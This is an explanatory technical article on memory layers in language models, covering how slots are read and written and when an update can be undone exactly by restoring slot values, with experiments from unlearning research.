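# Shared memory slots and the limits of undoing a language model's learning slot by slot

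## What is a memory slot, and how does a model learn by changing one?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. It stores what it learns in training in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that turn an input into a prediction. A conventional model uses the same weights for every token, so it is hard to find the few that hold a particular fact. Some models also contain a memory layer, a large trainable table from which the model reads only a few entries, called slots, for each token. Researchers have taught such models new facts by changing a small number of slots and leaving every other weight in the model, known as the backbone, unchanged.

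A developer who trains a released model on a batch of documents may later learn that the batch held errors or somebody's private data. Undoing that one update while keeping the rest of the model is called a rollback. With an ordinary model, the safe method is to go back to a copy saved before the update and repeat all the later training. If the model has a memory layer, it might be enough to set the changed slots back to their old values. How well that works depends on how the model reads and writes its slots.

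### From the dense layer to the memory layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. The model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, the hidden state, and every block adds something to it. The first half of a block is the attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The second half is the dense layer, or feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. In its simplest form it computes

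$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$$

where $x$ is the token's vector, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. Every entry of both matrices enters the calculation for every token. A change to any of them can therefore alter the model's behaviour on all future inputs, as Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, point out.

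Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, replaced the dense layer in one or more blocks with a memory layer. They noted that one could also keep the dense layer and add the memory between blocks. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, scaled the replacement approach up to 128 billion memory parameters. Performance was best with about three memory layers sharing one table, and fell when more dense layers were replaced.

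The choice matters more when the model is already trained. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and tried both arrangements. Removing the trained dense layers damaged the model's general abilities. Keeping them and adding the memory's output on top, initially scaled by 0.01, left those abilities largely intact.

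### One read, step by step

Slot $i$ consists of a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, both vectors of trained weights that stay the same from one input to the next. Attention also uses keys and values, but it computes them anew from each input.

The layer first multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a learned matrix to get a query $q(x)$. It compares the query with the keys by taking inner products, each of which is a single number that grows as the two vectors line up. It keeps the $k$ slots with the highest scores and ignores the others:

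$$I = \text{top-}k\,\big(K\,q(x)\big)$$

Here $K$ is the whole list of keys and $I$ the set of winning slots. A softmax then turns the winners' scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer adds up the winners' values in those proportions:

$$s_i = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q(x))}{\sum_{j \in I}\exp(k_j \cdot q(x))}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i v_i$$

Last comes a gate, which scales each component of $y$ by an amount that depends on the token itself:

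$$\text{output} = \big(y \odot \mathrm{silu}(x^\top W_1)\big)\,W_2$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication component by component, and $\mathrm{silu}(z)$ is $z$ times a factor between 0 and 1. The projections $W_1$ and $W_2$ belong to the memory layer (different matrices from those in the dense layer above), and every read uses both. The block adds the output to the token's hidden state.

Suppose $k$ is 2, and slots 7 and 40 have the highest scores, 2 and 1. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, so $y = 0.73\,v_7 + 0.27\,v_{40}$. Adding a vector $\delta$ to the value of slot 7 changes $y$ by $0.73\,\delta$. If a token's query does not select slot 7, the change has no effect on its $y$.

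Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, ran their main experiments on a model with 1.3 billion base parameters and 22 layers. They replaced the dense layer at layer 12 with a lookup into 1 million slots, whose values hold 1,024 numbers each. The layer has four heads, which are four separate lookups with queries of their own, and each head reads 32 slots. That makes 128 slots per token, since 32 × 4 = 128; the figure of 1,024 slots per token that Lin and colleagues give at one point looks like a slip. The 128 values contain 131,072 numbers, where the dense layer used about 50 million weights for every token. (Their own count of 32,768 active parameters covers a single head.)

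### Product keys

Scoring a million keys for every token would take too much computation. Lample and colleagues avoided this by building each key from two halves. The layer stores two lists of $n$ half-keys, and every pairing of one half-key from each list is the key of one slot. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys address 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 slots, the size Berges and colleagues used in their basic comparison. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) writes the table position of the slot for the pair $(i, j)$ as $n \times i + j$.

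To search, the layer splits the query into halves $q_1$ and $q_2$. The score of a slot is then a sum of two parts:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = c_i \cdot q_1 + c'_j \cdot q_2$$

where $c_i$ comes from the first list and $c'_j$ from the second. The layer finds the best $k$ half-keys in each list and looks for the best $k$ sums among the resulting $k \times k$ pairs. This shortcut is exact. Suppose a slot $(i, j)$ belonged among the best $k$ overall although $c_i$ was outside the best $k$ of its list. Then at least $k$ other half-keys would score higher than $c_i$, each of them paired with $c'_j$ would beat $(i, j)$, and no room would remain for it. Lample and colleagues put the saving, for a table of this size and a small $k$, at about a factor of a thousand.

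With product keys, each slot has its own value but shares each half of its key with other slots, which makes changes to keys harder to undo cleanly. If each list holds 1,024 half-keys, every half-key is part of the keys of 1,024 slots. Adjusting one half-key shifts the addresses of all of them and may change which slots unrelated inputs read. That is a good reason to freeze the keys and train only the values, as Lin and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both do. The heads add a smaller complication. In Lample and colleagues' design, each head has its own half-keys but all heads share one table of values, so a token can reach the same value through more than one head.

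### Writing to a slot

In ordinary training, a program runs text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce that error. It then moves every weight a little. Lin and colleagues changed this last step. They took 1,000 trivia questions, rephrased each as a statement (for example, that the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* is called Vienna), and filled a batch with paraphrases of a single statement.

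The forward pass runs as usual, and every slot that a token reads contributes to the prediction. A batch of 64 sequences of 64 tokens makes up to 524,288 reads, many of them of the same slots. From the slots that the batch has read, the method picks 500 that this batch uses heavily and ordinary text uses seldom. The gradient then flows back from the prediction error through the frozen upper layers to the memory layer. Without a restriction it would reach the value of each slot that any token read:

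$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = \sum_{t\,:\,i \in I_t} s_{t,i}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_t}$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error, $t$ runs over the tokens that read slot $i$, and $s_{t,i}$ is the weight of the slot in that read. (With several heads the sum also runs over heads.) Lin and colleagues block this for all but the chosen slots with one line of code. In symbols, with $m$ the table of values, $b$ a mask that is 1 for chosen slots and 0 for others, and $\mathrm{sg}$ an operation that passes a number forward but lets no gradient back,

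$$m \leftarrow m\,b + \mathrm{sg}(m) - \mathrm{sg}(m\,b)$$

The right-hand side is $m + m - m$ for a chosen slot, where the gradient flows through the first term, and $0 + m - 0$ for any other slot, where no gradient flows. Both equal $m$, so the mask does not change the prediction. The training step then changes at most 500 values of 1,024 numbers each and leaves the keys, the gate and the backbone unchanged.

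Training changes only the slots' values, so a question about the cat can use the new fact only if its tokens select at least one of the changed slots. Lin and colleagues found that the question and all the paraphrases of the Vienna fact shared 169 slots, and that training 25 slots per batch was enough for a correct answer. For most facts, the number of shared slots was between 100 and 500. "Changing a slot" is therefore shorthand, since even one small fact is spread over dozens of slots.

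The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects how local a write is. Lin and colleagues switched from AdamW, a common default, to plain gradient descent after noticing that momentum and weight decay interact with sparsity in unexpected ways, and forgetting fell further. Momentum carries past gradients forward, so it can change a slot on a training step where the model did not select it.

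Full finetuning, by contrast, changes every weight, about 494 million in Gupta and colleagues' small model. LoRA, a popular alternative, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. These matrices contain about 9 million numbers in the same model, but they still act on every token. The sparse updates in that comparison changed at most 1.38 million numbers per step, and they directly affect only tokens that read the selected slots.

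### Hashed n-gram tables

In a second family of memory layers, the text itself determines the address. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a module called Engram. At each position, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens and feeds each of these n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive tokens) to several hash functions. A hash function is fixed arithmetic that turns its input into a row number, and each row is a slot. If every word is one token, then at the end of "Princess of Wales" Engram looks up "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales" with eight hash functions each, so it reads 16 rows. It has no keys to train and does no search, and the same words always select the same rows.

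Engram joins the 16 rows into one vector $e$ and passes it through a gate:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)^\top\,\mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \tilde v = \alpha\, W_V e$$

Here $h$ is the token's hidden state, $d$ is its length, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned projections, and $\sigma$ is now the sigmoid function, which returns a number between 0 and 1. When the stored row fits the context badly, $\alpha$ falls towards zero and the row has little effect. The original design then mixes neighbouring positions with a short convolution and adds the result to the hidden state before the attention layer. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek's released model drops the convolution, while Qwen's keeps one of width 4 and dilation 3. A slot in the Qwen model can therefore act directly at the position that reads it and three, six and nine tokens later.

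Tables of this kind are already part of large released models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 196 billion Engram parameters beside a backbone of 552 billion (DeepSeek-AI, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*). Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 51 billion such parameters (Qwen Team, 2026, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*), and *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (2026) reports that its table has 320 million rows. N-gram tables make up 31.4 billion of the 68.5 billion parameters in LongCat-Flash-Lite, the model that *EngramEdit* (2026) uses to test fact editing.

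| Model | What fixes the address | Slots read per token | Numbers per slot | Size of the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' 1.3B model | learned keys | 128 | 1,024 | about 1 billion numbers |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | hash of the last 2 or 3 tokens | 16 | 160 | about 51 billion |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | hash of the last 2, 3 or 4 tokens | 12 | 256 | about 31 billion |

The fixed addresses in a hashed table help with a rollback because anyone who has the hash functions can list the slots a sentence will use without running the model, and later training doesn't change that list. A layer with learned keys computes its query from the hidden state, so training in an earlier layer can change which slots are used. However, a hashed table matches wording rather than meaning. *Atoms, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports that facts written to such tables can be recalled with the trained wording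 and a modest set of reformulations, but not reliably with other paraphrases. Two unrelated n-grams can also hash to the same row, and using several hash functions only makes it less likely that they share every row.

Anyone who writes to these tables faces the same choice of whether to train the weights around the slots too. *Writability and the Pathway* (2026) attached new memory modules to a frozen GPT-2, a small, early language model. Training only the rows was enough for the model to reproduce every trained completion, and training the shared projections as well made its other outputs drift more.

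### From writing to resetting

When an update changes only slot values, the list of what it changed is short and complete. For one step of Lin and colleagues' fact training, a log of the old values would take up about 2 megabytes (512,000 numbers at four bytes each), whereas the same log for full finetuning is a second copy of the model. With the log, a developer can restore the slots by putting the saved values back. The developer can also subtract the change that the update made, which gives the same result if nothing else has changed the slots since. Without a log, the developer can only zero the slots, which means setting them to zero or to fresh random values. This also erases whatever they held before the update.

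*User as Engram* (2026) provides some direct evidence that a write can be this contained. It describes writing sixteen facts into the n-gram rows of a small model, with one trigger phrase per fact. The writes caused exactly zero change at any position other than the trigger, at any layer. But sixteen facts are few compared with Lin and colleagues' thousand trivia facts, which, at one step per fact and up to 500 slots per step, could change as many as 500,000 of the million slots. If they changed far fewer, many facts must have changed the same slots.

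*Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) makes it possible to undo learning by leaving the pretrained table of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next unchanged and putting all new writing in a separate sparse patch. The model reads the sum of the two. Clearing the patch restores the original model, but it also removes everything anyone has written since release. Removing a single document is harder because each write to a row blends the new content with what earlier writes left in the patch, and the row keeps only the blend.

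## What counts as a clean rollback, and when is it exact?

A clean rollback of a single update should remove the knowledge that the update added, restore everything the model knew before it, and preserve the effects of all other updates, earlier and later. It is easy to meet one of these conditions without the others. Zeroing the changed slots doesn't restore what they held before the update, and going back to the model as released also removes the other updates.

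### Ways to undo an update

Suppose the developer has made updates $1$ to $T$ since release and now wants to undo update $u$. Let $v_i^{(t)}$ be the value of slot $i$ after update $t$, and let $\delta_i^{(t)} = v_i^{(t)} - v_i^{(t-1)}$ be the change that update $t$ made to it.

| Operation | What the developer does | What the developer must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a checkpoint | Reload every weight of the model as it was before update $u$ | A full copy of the model |
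| Restore | Set each slot that update $u$ changed to $v_i^{(u-1)}$ | The old values of those slots |
| Subtract | Set each of those slots to $v_i^{(T)} - \delta_i^{(u)}$ | The changes |
| Zero | Set each of those slots to zero or to a fresh random value | A list of the slots |
| Restore and retrain | Put all slots back to their values before update $u$, then repeat updates $u+1$ to $T$ | The old values for update $u$ and all later ones, and the later training data |

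A plain restore affects only the slots that update $u$ changed. Before retraining, the developer must also restore the slots that later updates changed, or retraining would apply those updates twice.

### Which model should the result match?

There are too many possible prompts to check the three demands on each one. It is easier to identify a model that meets all three and check whether the rollback reproduces it.

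A clean rollback of update $u$ should give a model that lacks the knowledge $u$ added, keeps all the knowledge from before $u$ and includes every other update. If $u$ was the latest update, the checkpoint from just before it meets all three conditions. If $u$ is older, that checkpoint also lacks every update made since, so the right comparison is the counterfactual model, the one that would exist had the developer made every update except $u$.

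The research field that studies such removals, machine unlearning, has a formal version of this standard. *SoK* (2026), a survey, defines exact unlearning by the condition

$$\Pr[\,\mathcal U(\Gamma(D), D, D_f) \in S\,] = \Pr[\,\Gamma(D \setminus D_f) \in S\,]$$

where $\Gamma$ is the training procedure, $D$ the data, $D_f$ the part to remove, $\mathcal U$ the removal procedure and $S$ any set of possible models. Training involves random choices, so the condition compares probabilities: removal must produce each possible model as often as training without the data would. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, use a looser standard. It requires only that the predictions of the two models differ, on average over a test set, by less than some tolerance.

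"The model trained without the data" can still mean several models. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, removed the same 1% of records from a late stretch of a training run in three ways. One replaced the records with blanks that had no influence on training, one dropped them from their batches, and one repacked the remaining records into new batches. All three runs trained on the same retained records, but only the run with blanks matched a separate reference run bit for bit. The weights of the other two were at distances of 0.33 and 1.95 from it. Each is a legitimate way to train without the data, so a developer who claims an exact rollback has to specify which counterfactual run is the target. Slot updates make the target easier to specify if each document had its own training steps, because the counterfactual run can skip those steps and leave the other batches unchanged.

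### Why restoring the latest update is exact

A model's output on a given input depends on its weights and on the software and hardware that run it. In a model with a memory layer, the weights consist of the backbone, the keys and the slot values. Undoing the latest update reproduces the earlier checkpoint exactly under three conditions.

The first condition is that the update trained only slot values, so the backbone and the keys still match the checkpoint. Lin and colleagues meet this condition, but in Goyal and colleagues' version, the keys that a batch retrieves also receive gradients, so restoring only the values would leave those keys altered. Logging the keys as well fixes this.

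Second, the developer restores every changed slot from a full-precision copy. The trainable slots differ from step to step, so the log has to cover all steps, but it only needs each slot's value from before its first change. In their second experiment, Lin and colleagues trained on 1,824 passages from Wikipedia, with one step per passage and up to 10,000 slots per step. Saving the old values at every step would take about 75 gigabytes, whereas a copy of the whole table takes about 4. The log should also record every slot the optimiser changed, which can include slots the mask didn't select if the optimiser uses momentum or weight decay.

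Even here, restoring the old values is more precise than subtracting the update, because computers round the result of every addition. If a slot held 0.00000001 and the update added 1, the sum in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is exactly 1, and subtracting 1 gives 0. Such errors are usually tiny, but restoring a saved copy avoids them. If the update contained private data, the saved change $\delta_i^{(u)}$ also encodes what the model learned from that data, so the developer must delete it too, whereas the old values contain nothing from the update.

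Third, no update came later. Every slot that the latest update left alone then still has its checkpoint value, and the restore has returned the others to theirs. All the weights equal those of the checkpoint, so the model gives the same output as the checkpoint on every input. The developer can confirm that the weights match by comparing checksums, as Abdullah X did for a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

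A developer who plans to continue training also needs to restore the optimiser's state. Abdullah X points out that two models with equal weights but different stored momentum will learn differently from the same next batch. Plain gradient descent, which Lin and colleagues used, keeps no momentum, so it avoids this problem.

The argument depends on the saved copy. Without one, a developer can try to remove knowledge by gradient ascent, which trains on the unwanted data with the direction of each step reversed. Yu and colleagues finetuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders, then ran the same removal procedure on one of the datasets. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by over 20% between orders. In the smallest Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability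 of the unwanted responses by 5.3 to 7.9 when their dataset had come first, second or third, but by only 0.18 when it had come last. So the most recent training was the hardest to remove by gradient ascent, although it is the easiest to undo from a log of old slot values. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that alter training in advance to make removal possible, which include keeping such a log.

### When shared slots matter

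Restoring the old slot values undoes the latest update no matter which other inputs read those slots. Suppose the update wrote to slots that thousands of unrelated inputs also read, and made the model worse at all of them. Restoring the old values repairs that damage and removes the new knowledge. Lin and colleagues found that the model forgets more when training picks slots by how often the batch reads them, without regard to ordinary text. Choosing slots carefully therefore matters for a model that will keep its updates, but not for undoing the latest one.

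Sharing matters if the developer zeroes the slots, because the other inputs that read them also lose the old values. It also matters if the update changed the backbone. Restoring only the slots would then combine their old values with a backbone that training had adjusted to the new ones, and this mismatch would affect every input that reads a shared slot. Some of the new knowledge may also remain in the backbone, which is leakage. The developer can avoid the mismatch and the leakage by saving and restoring the backbone too, but that amounts to keeping a full checkpoint.

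The last case is undoing an older update, which can be inexact even when no two updates changed the same slot. Suppose a token reads slots 7 and 40 with equal weights, so that $y = 0.5\,v_7 + 0.5\,v_{40}$, and that the prediction is right when $y = 2$. Both slots start at 0. Update A sets $v_7$ to 2, which makes $y$ equal to 1. Update B trains only slot 40 and stops when the prediction is right, at $v_{40} = 2$. If the developer then restores slot 7 to 0, $y$ falls to 1, half the value that update B had trained it to reach. In the counterfactual model, update B would have started from $y = 0$ and raised $v_{40}$ to 4.

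For any slot, the difference between the actual and the counterfactual value is

$$v_i^{(T)} - \tilde v_i^{(T)} = \delta_i^{(u)} + \sum_{s=u+1}^{T}\big(\delta_i^{(s)} - \tilde\delta_i^{(s)}\big)$$

where the tilde marks values and changes in the counterfactual model. Subtracting removes the first term. It gives the counterfactual model only if the sum is zero for every slot, that is, if the differences that update $u$ caused in later updates cancel out. A simple way to guarantee this, under plain gradient descent, is for no later training text to read a slot that update $u$ changed. The later updates then compute the same gradients with or without it. Shared slots make that unlikely, since a single training batch can make half a million reads.

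Ramesh (2026), in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, proved a condition of the same kind for another kind of memory, the running numerical state that some models build up as they read a conversation. He also tested subtraction in Kimi Linear, an open model with 48 billion parameters, by saving the difference that a single record made to the state. After 4,096 further tokens, the state still differed by 4.5% from the state of a run that had never seen the record. Subtracting the saved difference raised the error to 27.5%, because the state decays as the model reads and the saved difference was by then far too large. Plain gradient descent doesn't shrink old slot values, but an optimiser with weight decay does, so a late subtraction would overshoot there for the same reason.

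Correcting for the decay helped surprisingly little. When Ramesh carried the saved difference through all the later steps before subtracting it, the error was 4.4%. Almost all the remaining error came from the later text, which the model had processed differently because of the record. This error corresponds to the sum in the equation above, but these percentages don't measure how large that sum becomes for slot updates.

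Removing stored updates has the same weakness in federated learning, where many devices train on their own data and a server combines their updates. *CULypso* (2026), a scheme for networks of vehicles, removes one vehicle's updates from the stored totals. The result is approximate because the other vehicles computed their updates on a model that already included the removed ones. The scheme adds some rounds of training to correct for this.

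### Undoing updates in reverse order

A developer can undo an older update $u$ exactly, using only the log, by undoing the updates in reverse order. Undoing the latest update gives the model as it was after update $T-1$, which can then be undone the same way, and so on back through update $u$. This always works if the log covers everything the updates changed. But it returns the model to the checkpoint from before update $u$, so it discards every later update, good or bad. The log's only advantage over saving that checkpoint is that it takes less storage.

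After rolling back to a checkpoint, the developer has to train on the later data again to recover its updates. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) turned this into a general method called SISA, which splits the data among several separate models, trains each model on its share in slices, and saves the weights before each slice. To remove a record, the developer reloads the affected model from just before the slice containing that record and retrains it from there without the record.

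If the developer has recorded the order of the data, the random seeds and the learning rates, this retraining can reproduce the counterfactual model bit for bit. Abdullah X showed this for language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, each on a single graphics processor. Without these records, retraining gives a model that could have been produced by training without the removed update. That model satisfies the definition in *SoK*, but the developer can't check it against a reference copy.

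The amount of training to repeat depends on where the removed material sits in the run. If $m$ removed items lie at random positions, the expected share of the run to repeat is about $m/(m+1)$, or half the run for one item and 95% for twenty. When Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the records from the largest run, the repeat took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original. A memory layer does not change this fraction. To remove one randomly chosen fact from Lin and colleagues' thousand, trained one step at a time, the developer would have to repeat about 500 steps on average. That is a modest amount of work if the developer still has the later training texts.

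The method also works for repeated requests. *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) proves this for a federated setting, provided nobody chooses later deletions based on random choices revealed by earlier training or removal. In Ramesh's experiments with Kimi Linear, returning to a saved state and rereading the remaining text matched the reference exactly in all 80 test conversations. It also worked when he deleted two records in turn, in either order, and added a new one in between.

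### An edit that passes one comparison and fails the other

Another paper by Ramesh, *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026), studies deletion from a chat assistant's memory and illustrates why the reference model matters. It uses Gemma 3, an open model from Google. As the model reads a conversation, its attention layers store a row for each token, made up of a key and a value, and later tokens read these rows. The rows are temporary and no training is involved, but like slots they are separate entries that a program can find and remove. In the 4-billion-parameter version, Ramesh added a gate to the five attention layers that look back over the whole conversation. The gate computes a coefficient for each row from the stored keys and multiplies the row's attention weight by it, so a row with a coefficient of zero has no effect.

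He also recorded which exchange between user and assistant had produced each row. To delete an exchange, his program excludes its rows and recomputes the coefficients of the rest. He compared the result with two references:

- A refit on the retained rows, in which a separate solver recomputes the coefficients but leaves the surviving keys and values as they are. This checks that the program carried out the intended edit.
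- A rebuild, in which the model reads the whole conversation again without the deleted exchange. This is the equivalent of the counterfactual model.

The two can differ because the model had access to the deleted exchange when it computed every later row. If that exchange was the last one, it could not have influenced any of the remaining rows.

Ramesh measured the differences as KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities for the next token. Over 32 questions about eight records on fictitious authors, the largest divergence between the edit and the refit was $6.48 \times 10^{-11}$, well below his tolerance of $10^{-6}$. He then compared the edit with the rebuild in 16 longer conversations, 10 of which met his conditions for a fair test. The average divergence on the question about the deleted exchange was 2.15. In the same 16 conversations, the edit and the refit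 never differed by more than $1.75 \times 10^{-16}$.

The edit removed too much. It lowered the log probability of the deleted answer by 8.33, compared with 6.57 for the rebuild. Ramesh notes that someone with a reference model could look for suspiciously unlikely answers. A cruder method, which only scaled down the coefficients of the deleted rows, came closer to the rebuild, with a divergence of 0.30.

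The difference was much smaller in the answers the model wrote. Ramesh generated answers for 96 conversations, three for each of 32 deleted exchanges. The model gave the deleted answer in 15 of them after the edit, in 13 after the rebuild, and in 54 when he left the exchange in place and told the model to forget it. The 95% interval for the difference between edit and rebuild ran from 0 to 5.2 percentage points, so a small difference remains possible.

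The rebuild gave the deleted answer 13 times. A model can produce an answer from the remaining text, from its original training or by a lucky guess. The first requirement for a rollback, that the deleted answer is gone, is therefore met when the model is no more likely to give that answer than the reference model is. A developer who insists on zero correct answers is asking for more than a clean rollback.

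The edited model matched the rebuilt one in some cases and not in others. In one conversation, the user mentioned a mortgage pre-approval of \$350,000 and later corrected it to \$400,000. With the correction deleted, both models answered \$350,000. In another, about whether the user owned a spare screwdriver, the edited model answered "Yes" and the rebuilt one "No". Ramesh also ran a membership attack, which uses the model's probabilities to guess whether a record was ever in memory. The attack scored 0.517 when pooled over 16 records, where 0.5 is chance. When scored separately for each record, it was above 0.5 for all 16, with a median of about 0.67.

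These results come from one configuration of a small model, and their single author runs the company behind the work. With the same settings, the gated 1-billion-parameter model could pass the recall and feasibility checks for only three of the eight records, compared with seven before he added the gate. A simplified version of the edit took about as long as rebuilding the gated memory. Since the study changes no trained weights, we can't use its numbers to estimate how far a restored memory layer would be from its counterfactual model. But the two comparisons carry over directly. A developer who restores the slots of an older update and confirms that each one matches the log has done the equivalent of the refit check, which would pass however much the update had influenced later ones.

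Ramesh's companion paper, *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (2026), adds that a row whose coefficient is zero can be dropped without affecting the current memory, but might have become active after a later addition. A proof that a removal changes nothing now therefore doesn't cover the memory as it grows. Undoing the latest update with a bit-for-bit restore avoids this problem, because two models with identical weights and optimiser states stay identical under identical later training.

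## Why do unrelated inputs read the same slots?

Some sharing of slots is necessary, because a question has to read some of the slots that hold its answer. Sharing between unrelated texts is what makes an older update hard to undo. Its frequency depends on how often ordinary text reads each slot.

### Measuring traffic

The most direct method is to run a large sample of ordinary text through the model and count how often each slot is read. A slot's read share $p_i$ is its count divided by the total. If all $N$ slots in the table are used evenly, every share is $1/N$.

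If we pick two reads at random from unrelated texts, the chance that they hit the same slot is the sum of the squared shares. One divided by this sum is an effective size, the number of slots in an evenly used table where reads would coincide just as often:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Suppose a table has 1 million slots. Half of all reads fall evenly on 1,000 of them, and the other half fall evenly on the remaining 999,000. Each busy slot gets 0.0005 of the reads, so together the busy slots add 1,000 × 0.0005² = 0.00025 to the sum of squared shares. The quiet slots add only 0.00000025. The effective size is therefore about 4,000, and two unrelated reads coincide about 250 times as often as they would if the model used the whole table evenly. At 128 reads per token, as in the model of Lin and colleagues, two unrelated tokens would have about four reads in common on average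 (128 × 128 / 4,000), compared with 0.016 under even use.

The shares also show how many reads an update can affect. In this table, an update that changes 500 busy slots affects a quarter of all reads, while one that changes 500 quiet slots affects about one read in 4,000.

Lample and colleagues used two other measures. Usage is the fraction of slots that a test text reads at least once. The other is a KL divergence, here a measure of how far the reads are from an even spread:

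$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N + \sum_i z_i \ln z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the slot's share of the total softmax weight. It is zero if all slots get the same weight. Because it adds up weights, a slot that many tokens select with a tiny weight hardly counts. That is sensible for predicting damage, since a small weight means a small effect on the output. But even a read with a tiny weight is enough to spoil an exact rollback of an older update.

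The KL can be low even when a small group of slots gets a disproportionate share of the reads. Suppose 10% of reads fall on 100 slots in a table of a million, the rest fall evenly on the others, and all reads have equal weight. The KL is only 0.60, but the effective size is about 9,900. In the earlier example, with an effective size of 4,000, the KL is 2.76. Usage is 100% in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

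### What batch counts miss

Lin and colleagues measure traffic more coarsely. They run 1,000 random batches of DCLM, a collection of web text for pretraining, and count how many batches read each slot at least once. They use this count to steer new knowledge away from shared slots. The count takes little space to store, but a slot read once in a batch counts the same as one read a thousand times.

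If a batch makes $R$ reads and these are independent, the chance that it reads a slot with share $p$ is

$$1-(1-p)^R \approx 1-e^{-pR}$$

The table below applies this formula to a million slots and 128 reads per token, with the two batch sizes that Lin and colleagues use for training on facts and on documents.

| Slot's traffic compared with an even share | Batches out of 1,000 that read it (64 sequences of 64 tokens) | Batches out of 1,000 that read it (64 sequences of 512 tokens) |
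|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 51 | 343 |
| Equal | 408 | 985 |
| 10 times | 995 | 1,000 |
| 500 times | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With the smaller batches, a slot with 10 times the average traffic looks almost the same as one with 500 times the average. With the larger batches, even an average slot looks nearly as busy as the busiest. Counting the sequences that read each slot would show the differences more clearly. A sequence of 64 tokens makes 8,192 reads, so about 8% of sequences would read the slot with 10 times the average traffic, and 98% would read the one with 500 times the average.

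Real reads aren't independent, because a topic comes up many times in one article and not at all in the next hundred. A slot that stores cricket terms might get thousands of reads from a handful of articles. Batch counts capture this clustering and a total read count doesn't, so it makes sense to record both. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing slots by sequence, or weighting by the size of the counts, as future work.

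### How evenly do models use their slots?

The most detailed figures come from Lample and colleagues, who trained six-layer transformers on news articles and measured slot usage on 5,000 held-out articles. They tested the memory layer with and without batch normalisation of the queries, which centres each component of the query on zero and gives it a standard scale across a batch.

| Slots in the table | Usage without normalisation | Usage with normalisation | KL without | KL with |
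|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 100% | 100% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 262,144 | 64.4% | 97.9% | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| 1,048,576 | 25.8% | 80.3% | 2.06 | 0.95 |

In the largest table, about 207,000 slots went unread even with normalisation, and about 778,000 without it. A small test set is unlikely to explain this, because 5,000 articles at the corpus average of about 700 words should produce some 450 million reads, or more than 400 per slot. Other kinds of text might still have reached some of the unread slots, since the training and test text were both news.

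The unread slots did not improve the model's predictions. Without normalisation, the million-slot model predicted text only as well as a normalised model with a quarter as many slots. In a table with 262,144 slots, doubling the reads per token from 64 to 128 raised the share of slots used from around 70% to 97.9%.

These are small models from 2019. Berges et al. and Lin et al. trained larger ones but give no figures for how reads were distributed across slots, so it is unclear how well the numbers apply to larger models.

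A more recent measurement comes from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small dense networks, called experts. *Reproducible Evaluation of MoE Expert Caching* (2026) reports that the busiest 10% of expert blocks took 24.8% of accesses and the busiest 40% took 72.3%. These figures put the effective size at no more than about two thirds of the number of blocks, which is a fairly mild imbalance. However, the count appears to merge duplicate accesses, which hides some of the traffic to the busiest blocks, much as batch counts do. An expert is also far larger than a slot, so I don't expect these percentages to hold for slots.

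According to the same paper, the share of accesses that fall on a fixed set of blocks depends only on the access counts, not on their order. This does apply to slots, so a developer who has a read count for every slot can add up the shares for the slots that an update changed and learn what fraction of the reads on ordinary text go to them.

### General features and common words

Lin and colleagues suggest that some slots "may serve general purposes", such as helping to predict syntax or features of a broad domain. Every sentence has syntax, so texts on any subject would read the slots that help predict it.

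Their evidence for this is indirect. Picking slots only by how often the batch read them caused extra forgetting, and this effect grew when they trained only 50 slots per batch. The most-read slots therefore seem to include some that other tasks need, but this doesn't show what those slots do. To find out, one could list the tokens that read each of the most-read slots and check whether they are mostly punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of".

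They also found that the slots that a fact's paraphrases share are often the ones read at the boundaries of names. This fits the idea that the other positions in a sentence rely on more general slots, but they observed it in only a few example sentences.

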